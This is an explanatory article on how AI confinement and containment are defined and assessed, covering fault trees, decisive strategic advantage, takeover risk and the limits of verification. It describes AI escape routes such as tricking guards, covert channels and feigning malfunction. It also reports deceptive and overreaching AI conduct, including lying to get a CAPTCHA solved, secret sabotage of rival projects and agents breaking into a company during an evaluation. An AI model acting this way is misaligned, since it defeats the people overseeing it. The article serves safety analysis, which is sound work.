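# Confinement and containment of advanced AI: the definitions, the test of decisive strategic advantage, and the boundary between them

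## What confinement and containment mean, and the risk model that defines them

In AI safety, confinement and containment are measures that limit how an AI can affect the world. A developer might run an AI on a machine with no network connection, design its software so that it can only answer questions, or rely on other AI systems to restrain it. Writers use the two terms in several senses. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) defines both precisely as part of a model of how AI could cause a global catastrophe. It defines confinement as a restriction built into the AI system itself, and containment as any restriction, whether built in or applied from outside. In either case, the restriction must keep the AI from gaining decisive strategic advantage, which amounts to the power to dominate the world.

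Their subject was superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. None existed when they wrote, and they thought it far from certain that anyone would ever build one. Their model covers one way it could happen, in which people create a seed AI that can improve its own software or hardware or build a better successor. Each improved AI makes a further improvement, and this succession of ever more capable AIs is the takeoff. The mathematician I. J. Good had already described the idea in the 1960s, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could "design even better machines", resulting in an "intelligence explosion". Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, still treats that passage as a canonical statement of the hypothesis.

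According to Barrett and Baum, a seed AI could be worse than people at most tasks but especially good at programming and AI research, or it could be a complete emulation of a human brain running on a computer. In either case, the scenario is that the seed AI undergoes takeoff, becomes superintelligent, gains a decisive strategic advantage, and uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Containment covers anything that interrupts this sequence before the AI gains the advantage.

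### The definitions

The paper's glossary includes in the AI system its software, the hardware it runs on, and whatever it uses to sense and act, such as cameras, monitors that display text and robot arms. This broad definition determines which safeguards count as "built into" the system. Code that stops an AI from moving physical objects counts, and Barrett and Baum also count a metal box that blocks the machine's radio emissions.

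Confinement is any measure built into such a system that keeps it from gaining decisive strategic advantage by restricting what it can do to the rest of the world. The measure itself must also leave the rest of the world unaffected, or at least not affect it "to any significant extent". A containment measure need not be built into the system, and it may significantly affect the rest of the world. Containment therefore includes every confinement measure, plus measures that involve the rest of the world, such as AI enforcement, in which one or more AIs prevent others from gaining decisive strategic advantage.

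Takeoff limits restrict an AI's ability to improve itself repeatedly. Goal safety shapes the AI's aims without restricting its capabilities, so that an AI with decisive strategic advantage would not use it to cause a catastrophe. Safety, the broadest term in the glossary, covers any measure applied in any way to an AI system that lowers the risk of the AI causing a global catastrophe. It includes containment and goal safety, as well as steps people take before there is any AI to restrict, such as setting up a review board with the power to stop a dangerous project.

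Confinement is therefore a kind of containment, and containment is a kind of safety. An isolated computer is an example of all three. AI enforcement counts as containment and safety but not confinement, and goal safety counts only as safety.

One of Barrett and Baum's footnotes is hard to reconcile with this nesting. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and J. Pitt had argued that connecting an AI to the world could, in some circumstances, make it safer. Barrett and Baum reply that keeping the AI disconnected would still be confinement in those circumstances, since "confinement does not necessarily increase safety". But a measure that leaves the risk unchanged or raises it does not meet their definition of safety. The inconsistency seems to arise because they use the word in two senses. Taken literally, their definition covers only successful confinement, so an AI that gains decisive strategic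 advantage was not confined. Elsewhere they write of containment that fails and of AIs that escape it, which only makes sense if the word refers to the attempt. In their model, successful confinement rules out the catastrophe, but a developer can only choose to attempt it, and the attempt may fail and do harm in the process.

Takeoff limits are also a slightly loose fit for the glossary's definition of containment. A researcher might impose them to study how a takeoff proceeds rather than to contain the AI. The glossary also defines containment in terms of the AI's ability to affect the rest of the world, whereas a takeoff limit restricts the AI's ability to change itself. Takeoff limits do fit the broader definition in the body of the paper, where Barrett and Baum count any restriction on an AI as containment if it keeps a superintelligence from gaining decisive strategic advantage.

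### The fault tree

These definitions are used in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of events produce a given failure. Analysts have drawn fault trees for nuclear power plants and for inadvertent nuclear war. The failure is at the top, its causes branch out below, and a logic gate joins each group of causes to the event above. An AND gate means that the event above happens only if every cause in the group happens, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

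The event at the top of Barrett and Baum's tree is a global catastrophe at the hands of a superintelligence. Six conditions have to hold together for it to happen:

1. A takeoff can produce a superintelligence. Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors, whom Barrett and Baum cite for the doubters, thought it far from certain that humans could ever build an AI of human-level intelligence, or that such an AI could work its way up from there.
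2. Humans create a seed AI. Some project has to build it, since it will presumably not appear out of thin air.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe. Some writers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative for reasons of game theory. Stephen Omohundro argued the opposite: almost any simple goal could be unsafe, even playing chess well, because an AI could hoard the world's resources to play a better game.
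6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher from whom Barrett and Baum take the term decisive strategic advantage, argued that nothing could deter a superintelligence that had it.

Together, the first three conditions give the AI its decisive strategic advantage, and the last three mean that it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum can treat these two outcomes separately because they assume, while explicitly not endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not in itself a catastrophe. Under that assumption, a superintelligence that took over the world and ruled it kindly would be a failure of containment but not a catastrophe.

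Since all six conditions have to hold, preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, turned the tree into arithmetic by giving each condition a probability and multiplying:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

Here P is the probability of catastrophe and P₃ is the probability that containment fails. The formula is valid only if each probability is conditional on the ones before it or all six are independent. Halving P₃ halves P if the other five probabilities stay the same. But a measure that lowers P₃ can raise P₄, for instance if an AI isolated from people has less chance to learn what they value.

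The tree leaves out one route to superintelligence. Barrett and Baum (2017), in the companion chapter *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, drew a simpler diagram in which humans can also build a superintelligence directly, without a seed AI or a takeoff. Limits on takeoff would not apply in that case, so containment would depend entirely on whatever restrictions the builders had placed on the finished superintelligence.

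### How containment fails

Barrett and Baum divide the third condition into two branches, one for takeoff limits and one for what they call superintelligence containment, meaning restrictions on a superintelligence that already exists.

Takeoff limits can fail in a hard takeoff, which is too fast for humans to intervene, or in a soft takeoff, which leaves them room to do so. Other writers define takeoff speed by how long it takes. In the passages that Luuk quotes, Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, has self-improvement reaching superintelligence in weeks or less. Barrett and Baum say that an AI may take off at either speed by running on more hardware, developing faster hardware, or writing smarter software. The route affects which countermeasures make sense. They suggest that people with enhanced abilities, for example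 through brain-computer interfaces, might keep up with a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff would by definition be too fast even for them. Barrett and Baum also suggest that enhanced people might do better against faster hardware than against smarter software, because making hardware takes physical equipment, and humans can control access to it.

On the other branch, superintelligence containment fails if the developers never put any in place or if the AI escapes from it. Developers might not use containment because they lack the means, believe it would not work, or want their AI to gain decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum take their examples of escape from Bostrom: an AI could persuade or trick the people guarding it, reach the outside world through a channel the designers had not thought of, or pretend to malfunction so that somebody temporarily switches off the restrictions.

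Barrett and Baum contradict themselves in consecutive sentences about how the two branches combine. They first write that "containment fails if takeoff limits fail or if superintelligence containment fails", which describes an OR gate. They then restate this "in other words" as an AND gate, in which a superintelligence gains decisive strategic advantage if a seed AI takes off "and if the resulting ASI [artificial superintelligence] is not contained". The inconsistency was not introduced late, since both sentences appear in the same words in the preprint of *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016).

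Some invented numbers show what hangs on the difference. Suppose that takeoff limits fail with probability 0.5, that superintelligence containment fails with probability 0.4, and that the two failures are independent. With an AND gate, containment as a whole fails only when both parts fail:

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

With an OR gate it holds only when both parts hold, so the probability of failure is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7

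With the same two measures, the risk is three and a half times as high under OR as under AND. The advice to a developer also changes, because if better takeoff limits cut the 0.5 to 0.25, the combined risk would halve under AND, from 0.2 to 0.1, but would only fall from 0.7 to 0.55 under OR.

The AND reading is almost certainly right. If nobody stops a takeoff but the superintelligence stays locked in, containment has failed under the OR reading. But in Barrett and Baum's account, a failure of containment means that the AI gains decisive strategic advantage, and this AI has not gained it. Baum and colleagues also describe containment as working either by limiting self-improvement or by keeping a superintelligence from gaining decisive strategic advantage. One success is therefore enough, which fits only the AND reading.

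The OR is also doubtful because both ways in which superintelligence containment can fail require a superintelligence to exist, and in this model one exists only after takeoff limits have failed. The 0.4 is then best read as the probability that containment fails once a superintelligence exists. On that reading, AND still gives 0.2, but OR gives 0.5, which is just the probability that takeoff limits fail, so containment has no effect on the result. Barrett and Baum list confinement among the measures that could reduce the risk, so they cannot have intended a gate that makes confining a superintelligence irrelevant.

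They knew the difference. They marked two gates in the goal-safety part of the model "AND/OR?" because they could not tell whether one successful measure would be enough or several would have to succeed together, and they spelled out what each gate would imply. They expressed no such doubt about containment, so the most likely explanation is careless wording in the first sentence.

Even with the right gate, 0.2 may be too low, because it is correct only if the two failures are independent. Dung and Mai point out that the success of stacking several redundant protections against AI failures depends on how strongly the failures correlate. In the invented example, the chance that both parts fail could be as high as 0.4, double the independent figure, if superintelligence containment failed only when takeoff limits had also failed. For instance, the same flaw in a computer system that lets an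 AI get hold of extra hardware during takeoff might later let it escape its confinement.

Barrett and Baum connect their proposed interventions to particular places in this part of the tree. AI confinement and AI enforcement affect whether a superintelligence escapes, review boards affect whether developers put any containment in place, and human enhancement affects whether a soft takeoff outruns human control. In a footnote, they mention other types of containment, "measures taken by the rest of society and not built into the AI itself", and say that they do not model them as interventions. But enhanced humans and review boards are not built into an AI either, so the model does include some outside measures. Others are not modeled separately. An international treaty, for example, comes up only as a way to extend the reach of review boards across borders.

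### Other uses of the words

Outside this model, the same words have other meanings, which differ most in what counts as failure. In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and the third author of the paper on expert disagreement, defined AI confinement as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a "confinement authority" has approved the exchange. This definition does not involve world domination. Baum and colleagues quote it next to Barrett and Baum's and call the two slightly different, which is adequate for their purposes but understates the difference.

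In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote about testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level ability or better across the board. They call the box a "container", a modification of the software underneath the AI that keeps certain guarantees intact, and they define containment as the problem of building one that works. A container should close unintended channels of communication, stop the AI from doctoring the log files that researchers rely on, and let researchers return the hardware to a pristine state after each test. Most of this would be confinement in Barrett and Baum's terms, since it is built into the system. Unlike Barrett and Baum's glossary, the paper also grades containment as light, medium or heavy, according to how much performance, convenience and usefulness the developers give up.

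Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use a much stricter sense of containment in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, where they argue that it is impossible in principle. They assume that a superintelligence will contain a program that includes every program a universal Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer) can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating such a program, which they say is infeasible in theory and in practice. If the argument is sound, it counts against containment that works by calculating in advance what an AI will do. It seems weaker against a sealed box, which needs no such calculation. Barrett and Baum's definition covers both kinds of measure.

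Luuk cites the fault tree as a forerunner of his own chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe, but his conditions are different. His chain requires that a superintelligent agent exists, that it already has or quickly acquires the knowledge it needs, that it quickly turns that knowledge into control, that its control and knowledge together make it capable of catastrophe, and that it misuses this capability immediately. Containment is not one of these conditions. The closest thing to it is a restriction on control, and Luuk defines control as the set of actions that an agent has both the permission and the means to carry out.

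He argues that restrictions of this kind, together with limits on what an agent can know, do more for safety than limits on its intelligence. In the fault tree's terms, this favours confinement over takeoff limits. His evidence is a simulation in which agents of differing intelligence search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. In a fast digital setting, the superintelligent agent finished 77.2 times as quickly as one that picked its hypotheses almost at random. When some steps required a slow authorisation, it finished 18.0 times as quickly. The result depends a good deal on the simulation's design, because intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests next, not how long the test takes. Luuk concedes that the protection is weaker for purely digital work, where tests are quick.

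| Source | Term | What it covers | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Confinement | Restrictions built into the AI system | The AI gains decisive strategic advantage |
| Barrett and Baum | Containment | Any restriction, built in or external | The AI gains decisive strategic advantage |
| Yampolskiy, as quoted by Baum and colleagues | Confinement | Keeping an AI inside a closed environment | The AI exchanges information without authorisation |
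| Babcock and colleagues | Containment | Building a container for safe and reliable tests | The AI tampers with its environment or with the test results |
| Luuk | Restriction of control | Limits on the actions open to an agent | The agent gains enough control for a catastrophe |

Suppose an AI under test gets one unauthorised message past its developers, and the message has no consequences. Yampolskiy would say confinement had failed, and Babcock and colleagues would say the container had an unintended channel. By Barrett and Baum's definition, both confinement and containment would still hold, because the AI is no closer to dominating the world.

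## Decisive strategic advantage as the test of success

Barrett and Baum take their threshold, decisive strategic advantage, from page 78 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether confinement or containment succeeds depends on whether the AI gains this advantage, so judgments of success depend heavily on how one reads the phrase.

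"Complete" excludes an AI that could take over one country, or wreck most of the world's power grids but not rule what was left. "Sufficient to enable" means that an AI can have the advantage without ever using it. "Other advantages" could include money or allies. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, and one reader suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, since a few hundred men had defeated millions. Others objected that the victories owed much to European diseases and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI would have such help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

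Barrett and Baum draw the line at world domination without arguing for it at length. They chose to model scenarios in which a superintelligence seizes control from humanity because those scenarios had already drawn much attention, and they accept that AI could do great harm in other ways. The line still suits their model. People can respond to a misbehaving AI until it crosses the line. After that, Bostrom thought that nothing could deter it, and Barrett and Baum assume that nobody could repair a superintelligence's goals after takeoff, so the outcome depends on the goals it already has.

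Barrett and Baum assume that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage is not yet a catastrophe. They call this assumption contestable, but adopt it because much of the discussion of superintelligence "effectively takes this position" and because it makes a reasonable starting point. Anyone who thinks that losing control of the future is already a catastrophe for humanity would need a shorter fault tree, in which the catastrophe occurs as soon as containment fails and the three conditions about goals and deterrence are removed.

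### Four invented outcomes

Suppose an AI under test releases a virus that kills twenty million people, and its developers then shut it down. By Barrett and Baum's definition, containment held, because the AI never came close to ruling the world. They decline to define a major global catastrophe, so twenty million deaths may well qualify, but every path to catastrophe in their fault tree requires decisive strategic advantage. The tree would also miss an AI that could wipe out humanity only by destroying itself in the process. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because it may require that nobody can successfully attack the dominant party, now or later.

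If an AI steals fifty billion dollars from banks, containment has still held, unless the theft is a step towards something much larger. In the reading group, one commenter argued that a project able to steal faster than the world economy grows could end up with most of the world's wealth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that this would require the AI to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and that a firm rich enough to dominate the economy was more likely to have its own assets confiscated. He added that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would be equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar operation, which is still a modest fraction of world output.

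In the third case, companies and governments hand over payments, power grids, food distribution and hospitals to thousands of AI systems from different makers, until switching them all off would cause a famine. No single system could dominate the world. The glossary's test is whether "the AI" gains decisive strategic advantage, so each system counts as contained. Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum write of "the ASI(s)" gaining it, which allows several superintelligences to share the advantage. If the systems act together, the group might therefore have escaped containment even though no member has. If they don't, or if they are not superintelligent, containment has held on a literal reading, although people can no longer run the world without them.

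Finally, suppose an AI quietly acquires enough access to weapons, money and infrastructure to take over the world, but continues its usual work of answering customers' emails. Containment failed when the AI became able to take over, even though it has hurt nobody and may never do so.

The first and last verdicts are the hardest to accept, because containment counts as successful in a case where twenty million people are dead and as failed in a case where customers are getting their replies. The verdicts are less strange if the test is meant only to identify when humanity has lost the power to stop an AI. The test is a poor guide to how much damage an AI has done, so a developer who worries about the virus needs another measure.

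### Applying the test

The glossary defines only successful containment, but the fault tree includes AIs escaping from containment. The easiest repair is to use "containment" for the attempt and judge its success separately, over a stated period. If a vault holds an AI for five years and the AI gets out in the sixth, containment succeeded for five years. The definitions also imply that the containment measure has to be the reason the AI does not gain a decisive strategic advantage. A noughts-and-crosses program locked in the same vault would never dominate the world, but the vault would not be the reason. For any AI too weak to take over, the absence of a takeover is no evidence that the restrictions work.

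It is also hard to tell when an AI has become strong enough. Decisive strategic advantage is a capacity, so nobody may notice it until the AI uses it, and people cannot always agree on it even in hindsight. Another example from the reading group was the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One reader thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and rapidly building more bombs. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had good air defences and had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion. A third added that a country facing even odds of supremacy or destruction would probably not take the gamble, but an AI might. So the fact that nobody took over the world in 1945 does not show that nobody could have, and an AI's good behaviour is equally weak evidence that it lacks the advantage.

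The advantage is also relative. According to the EA Forum entry, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Containment could therefore fail even if the AI and the restrictions on it stay the same, for example because a rival AI that had been holding it back goes offline. Rivals can also increase the danger. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) considers two AIs, each of which could gain decisive strategic advantage if it prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act early, even with a slim chance of success. Containment holds if neither can ever dominate the world, but a premature attack could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

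The definitions differ on who holds the advantage. In Bostrom's chapter, the contenders are projects competing to build machine intelligence, and a project includes people. Barrett and Baum quote his definition but add "[the AI]" after "it", which leaves the owners out. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows an AI's advice on strategy, grows too powerful for society to stop, and becomes the dominant world power. Code from the AI helps by secretly sabotaging other companies' AI projects, though officially the AI only gives advice. Sotala describes the AI as "confined but effectively in control" and classes the case as decisive strategic advantage, but a strict reader of Barrett and Baum could reply that the advantage belongs to Google.

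One reasonable test is whether Google's managers could reject the AI's advice and keep their power. If they could, Google holds the advantage and is the source of the danger. If they could not, limiting the AI to giving advice no longer restricts it. Sotala thinks this could happen without any trickery. If the AI had never been wrong, people might be unwilling to risk their jobs by ignoring it.

### Other thresholds

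Sotala proposed a lower threshold, major strategic advantage, which an AI reaches once its technology and other advantages are great enough to put society at catastrophic risk. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths. An AI could reach this level without being superintelligent if it were exceptional at just cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. The AI that released the virus would meet this threshold. But major strategic advantage is still a capacity, so it is no easier to observe than decisive strategic advantage.

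A different approach is to look for the abilities an AI would need to take over. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) does this without relying on the concept of superintelligence. It defines a takeover as one or more AI systems taking control of the world, so that outcomes depend primarily on what they do and humans can no longer shut them down. A takeover becomes a takeover catastrophe if the systems use that control in a way that destroys a large amount of what is morally valuable, for instance by causing human extinction.

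Baum describes two classes of scenario. In a rapid takeover, a single system quickly gains enormous capabilities, perhaps by rewriting its own code or commandeering computers, and suppresses its rivals. In a gradual one, people entrust more and more of the economy to an interconnected set of AI systems until it can keep itself running without them, and they can no longer fend for themselves. This second class covers the invented case of the indispensable AIs, which Barrett and Baum's definition handles badly. From earlier writing on takeover, Baum then collects seven characteristics:

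1. Intelligence amplification: the AI can increase its own cognitive abilities, for instance by copying itself or running on more hardware.
2. Strategizing: it can plan for distant goals in the face of intelligent opposition.
3. Social manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, whether or not they know that they are doing so.
4. Hacking: it can find and exploit security flaws despite human resistance.
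5. Technology research: it can develop new technologies, such as weapons, on its own initiative.
6. Economic productivity: it can earn money, or automate so much of the economy that people become unnecessary.
7. Dangerous goals: it pursues goals that would lead to a catastrophic takeover.

The first six come from Bostrom's account of what a rapid takeover by a single system would need. Baum warns that the seven may be neither necessary nor sufficient. He combines them in a deliberately simple equation:

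R = P_T(C₁ … C₆) × P_K(C₇)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, and P_K is the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if it is able. P_T is close to the probability that an AI gains decisive strategic advantage. An AI that could seize control but answers emails has a high P_T and may have a low P_K. Baum does not specify the function inside P_T, because the abilities interact. For example, an AI that can deceive employees will find hacking easier, and one that earns money can pay for research. The equation has no separate term for containment, so a restriction can lower the risk only by weakening one of the abilities or making it harder to use.

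Recent official reviews tend to use the term "loss of control" instead. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies it to hypothetical scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 edition uses the term in much the same sense. An undeletable AI that had copied itself onto thousands of servers would meet this definition long before it could dominate anything. The definition also excludes an AI that has a decisive strategic advantage but still obeys its operators.

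| Outcome | Decisive strategic advantage | Major strategic advantage | Takeover | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills twenty million people, then its developers shut it down | No | Yes | No | No, since the developers regained control |
| An AI steals fifty billion dollars | No | No, from the theft alone | No | Only if nobody can stop it |
| Many AIs become indispensable | Not individually; arguable for the group | Yes, if the group could cause deaths on that scale | Yes, once outcomes depend mainly on the AIs | Yes, if people cannot take the functions back |
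| An AI could seize control but does not | Yes | Yes | Not yet | No, while it still obeys |

None of the four tests makes the others redundant. Only decisive strategic advantage covers the last case without also covering the first, so it is useful for studying the permanent loss of human power but not much use for counting disasters.

### Language models measured against Baum's list

Baum compared the language models available up to mid-2024 with his seven characteristics and concluded that the models fell well short of what a takeover would need. The clearest gap was in strategizing, which he thought was arguably the most important ability. In one test he cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that would still make sense with their words in reverse order. GPT-4 struggled even when they suggested a pattern. One of its answers was "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive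 to both need we".

He found large gaps elsewhere. Models had improved themselves only in narrow domains such as coding problems, while human-led industrial research drove real progress. He wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if existing models were doing most of the cutting-edge research. In hacking and science, people used the models as tools. The models did best at social manipulation and economic productivity. One had reportedly claimed to have impaired vision so that a human worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Their developers, however, were losing money. Baum judged P_T to be low, perhaps very low, for the models of the time. He did not put it at zero, partly because the models might have had abilities that nobody had found or that they were hiding.

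That assessment is now historical. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put GPT-4 at three and a half minutes. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Long technical tasks do not test whether a model can outwit an opponent, but they require far more planning than writing reversible sentences.

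Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. This share is well short of the majority Baum had in mind, but it is moving in the direction he warned about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, as METR described in a report that August. In 2024, Baum thought models needed further capabilities before they could carry out such operations by themselves.

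None of this shows that a current system could take over the world. But Baum advised governments and companies to monitor for increases in these same characteristics and, if they appeared, to consider stronger measures, including halting further research until the danger was resolved. He thought such measures might be unwarranted "unless and until such signs emerge".

### The incomputability argument

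Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general method can establish what an AI will do by examining it before it runs. Such a method would be better than monitoring, which gives only indirect evidence. Their proof, in the version that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021, rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

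Let R be the AI's program and D its input, which for a superintelligence could be the state of the whole world. Suppose that somebody has written a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always answers correctly whether running R on D will harm humans. The proof shows that this checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if that run ever ends, does something that harms humans.
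3. Running T on I harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If it answers "harmful", T halts, and if it answers "harmless", T runs forever.

The checker would therefore do what Turing proved impossible, so it cannot exist. Raising the threshold does not help, because the proof still works if its second step ends with the AI gaining decisive strategic advantage instead of harming somebody. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It does not apply to properties of the program's description. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be checked by counting, but it classes safety as a property of behaviour.

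The proof is about arbitrary programs, and it applies to a superintelligence only by assuming that a superintelligence could run any of them. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms humans. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects to the step from arbitrary programs to real ones. Engineers need to judge particular systems, and they predict some of the consequences of particular programs every day. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Mathematicians likewise can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though they have no procedure that settles every mathematical statement.

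CSER's first point is correct but not sufficient. If even a single AI can run any program it meets, no procedure can predict its behaviour on every possible input. CSER's second point is therefore more important: designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. The problems that people want solved are not arbitrary, and an AI could surpass humans at all of them without this ability. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated a similar point. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think that an AI meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not accept such limits. They mostly assert this rather than demonstrate it, and their proof does not depend on it.

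The proof also has less bearing on confinement than the paper's title suggests. In the third step, running T is harmless because, as Alfonseca and colleagues put it, "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained therefore starts from a perfectly confined machine. This is consistent, because they define containment as a strategy that blocks an AI's actions when they would be harmful and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy has to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, whereas a sealed box blocks them all. They point out that sealing the AI in a box also means losing its benefits. Whether anyone can build such a box depends on physics and engineering, not on computability theory.

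Verification is also hard for particular systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results on how hard it is. Even simple properties of a common type of neural network are NP-complete to verify, so no known method is fast in every case. For architectures that can run any program, Agarwal (2026) shows that it is undecidable whether the system has a given alignment property on all inputs. These are worst-case results, so a designer might still find a system that is easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend looking for one deliberately. They agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but they argue that developers can assemble an AI from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, and they would require that AI to stop after a finite number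 of steps. Nobody has yet shown that a system built this way could do what today's most capable models do.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that developers can fully verify and control a simple fixed program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, but concludes that they cannot fully control advanced AI, and that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake. The fault tree multiplies probabilities, which suggests that partial safety is possible. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that, in the best case, approximate methods could leave an arbitrarily small chance of misjudging whether a machine is harmful. If they are right, prediction alone can never reduce the probability of containment failure to zero. But cutting it from one in ten to one in a million would make a catastrophe 100,000 times less likely, if the other probabilities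 stayed the same.

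## A shielded and disconnected machine: confinement by hardware

A computer's circuits give off faint radio waves, which a closed metal box around the machine blocks. Barrett and Baum give such a box as an example of a measure that "could be considered confinement". Buying and installing the box affects the rest of the world, but their definition allows outside effects that are not significant.

They don't explain why the purchase is insignificant. It may be too small to matter, which leaves open how large an outside effect can be before it matters. The purchase also plays no part in how the box works, since the box would block radio however the developers obtained it. AI enforcement, by contrast, works only because something outside the AI restrains it.

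A metal box would rarely meet the full definition by itself, since a shielded machine with a network cable could still reach the internet. The box is enough only if every route except radio is already closed. Barrett and Baum also mention a more thorough kind of confinement, in which developers keep an AI completely disconnected from the world, for example while testing whether it is safe.

### What isolation cuts off

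A disconnected machine still has a power supply and people around it. Some routes between a machine and the world lie inside what Barrett and Baum call the AI system, while others lie partly or entirely outside it.

| Route | What isolation does | Inside the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Removes the connection | The machine's network hardware is; the network beyond it is not |
| Radio | Shields the machine | Yes, if the shield counts as part of the machine |
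| Power | Separates the machine's supply from shared circuits | The machine's own power unit is; the grid is not |
| Actuators, such as robot arms | Removes or locks them | Yes |
| People with access | Limits who may approach the machine and what they may do | No |

The shield is a borderline case of confinement, because the AI neither runs on it nor senses or acts through it. Barrett and Baum evidently treat equipment fitted around the machine as built in. By that reasoning, a locked steel room would also count as confinement, since it is a larger box, but a guard at the door would not. Background checks and a rule that two people must be present restrict staff rather than the machine, so they can be containment but not confinement. In practice, people have to switch the machine on, give it data and read its results, so even the best-shielded AI depends partly on measures outside the system.

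### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of confining a program is much older than most of the writing on superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a program, the "service", that belongs to somebody else. The service needs the customer's confidential data to do its job, and the customer wants to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson concentrated on leaks because they usually leave no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves the customer with wrong answers as evidence.

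He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels are files or other memory that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill, in which the service could encode information.
- Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. An example is the service's effect on the speed of a shared computer.

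A confined program could not leak anything if it never called any other program. Lampson considered this total isolation "quite impractical" because it would also rule out requests to the operating system, which can leak data even when they look innocent. He proposed instead that a confined program may call other programs only if the customer trusts them or they are confined too. The customer should also determine everything that the service puts into the legitimate and covert channels. The bill, for example, is a legitimate channel, so the customer calculates it from published terms, and the service's owner can refuse the job. To control covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the service down or generate meaningless activity to hide what the service is doing. This can be inefficient, so a customer who can accept some leakage might only limit how much information the channels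 can carry.

Lampson described confinement as a constraint on a program while it runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program". Barrett and Baum require the restriction to be built in, but into a system that includes the hardware, so the two descriptions are closer than they seem. Their purposes differ more. Lampson wanted to keep information secret, and a leak could defeat that purpose without giving anyone power over the world. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) brought the problem into the study of advanced AI, and its definition of confinement keeps Lampson's concern with unauthorised information.

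### When the program is an agent

In Lampson's example, the owner wrote the service and is waiting for the data. An AI with goals of its own doesn't need such an owner and could look for anyone willing to act on a message.

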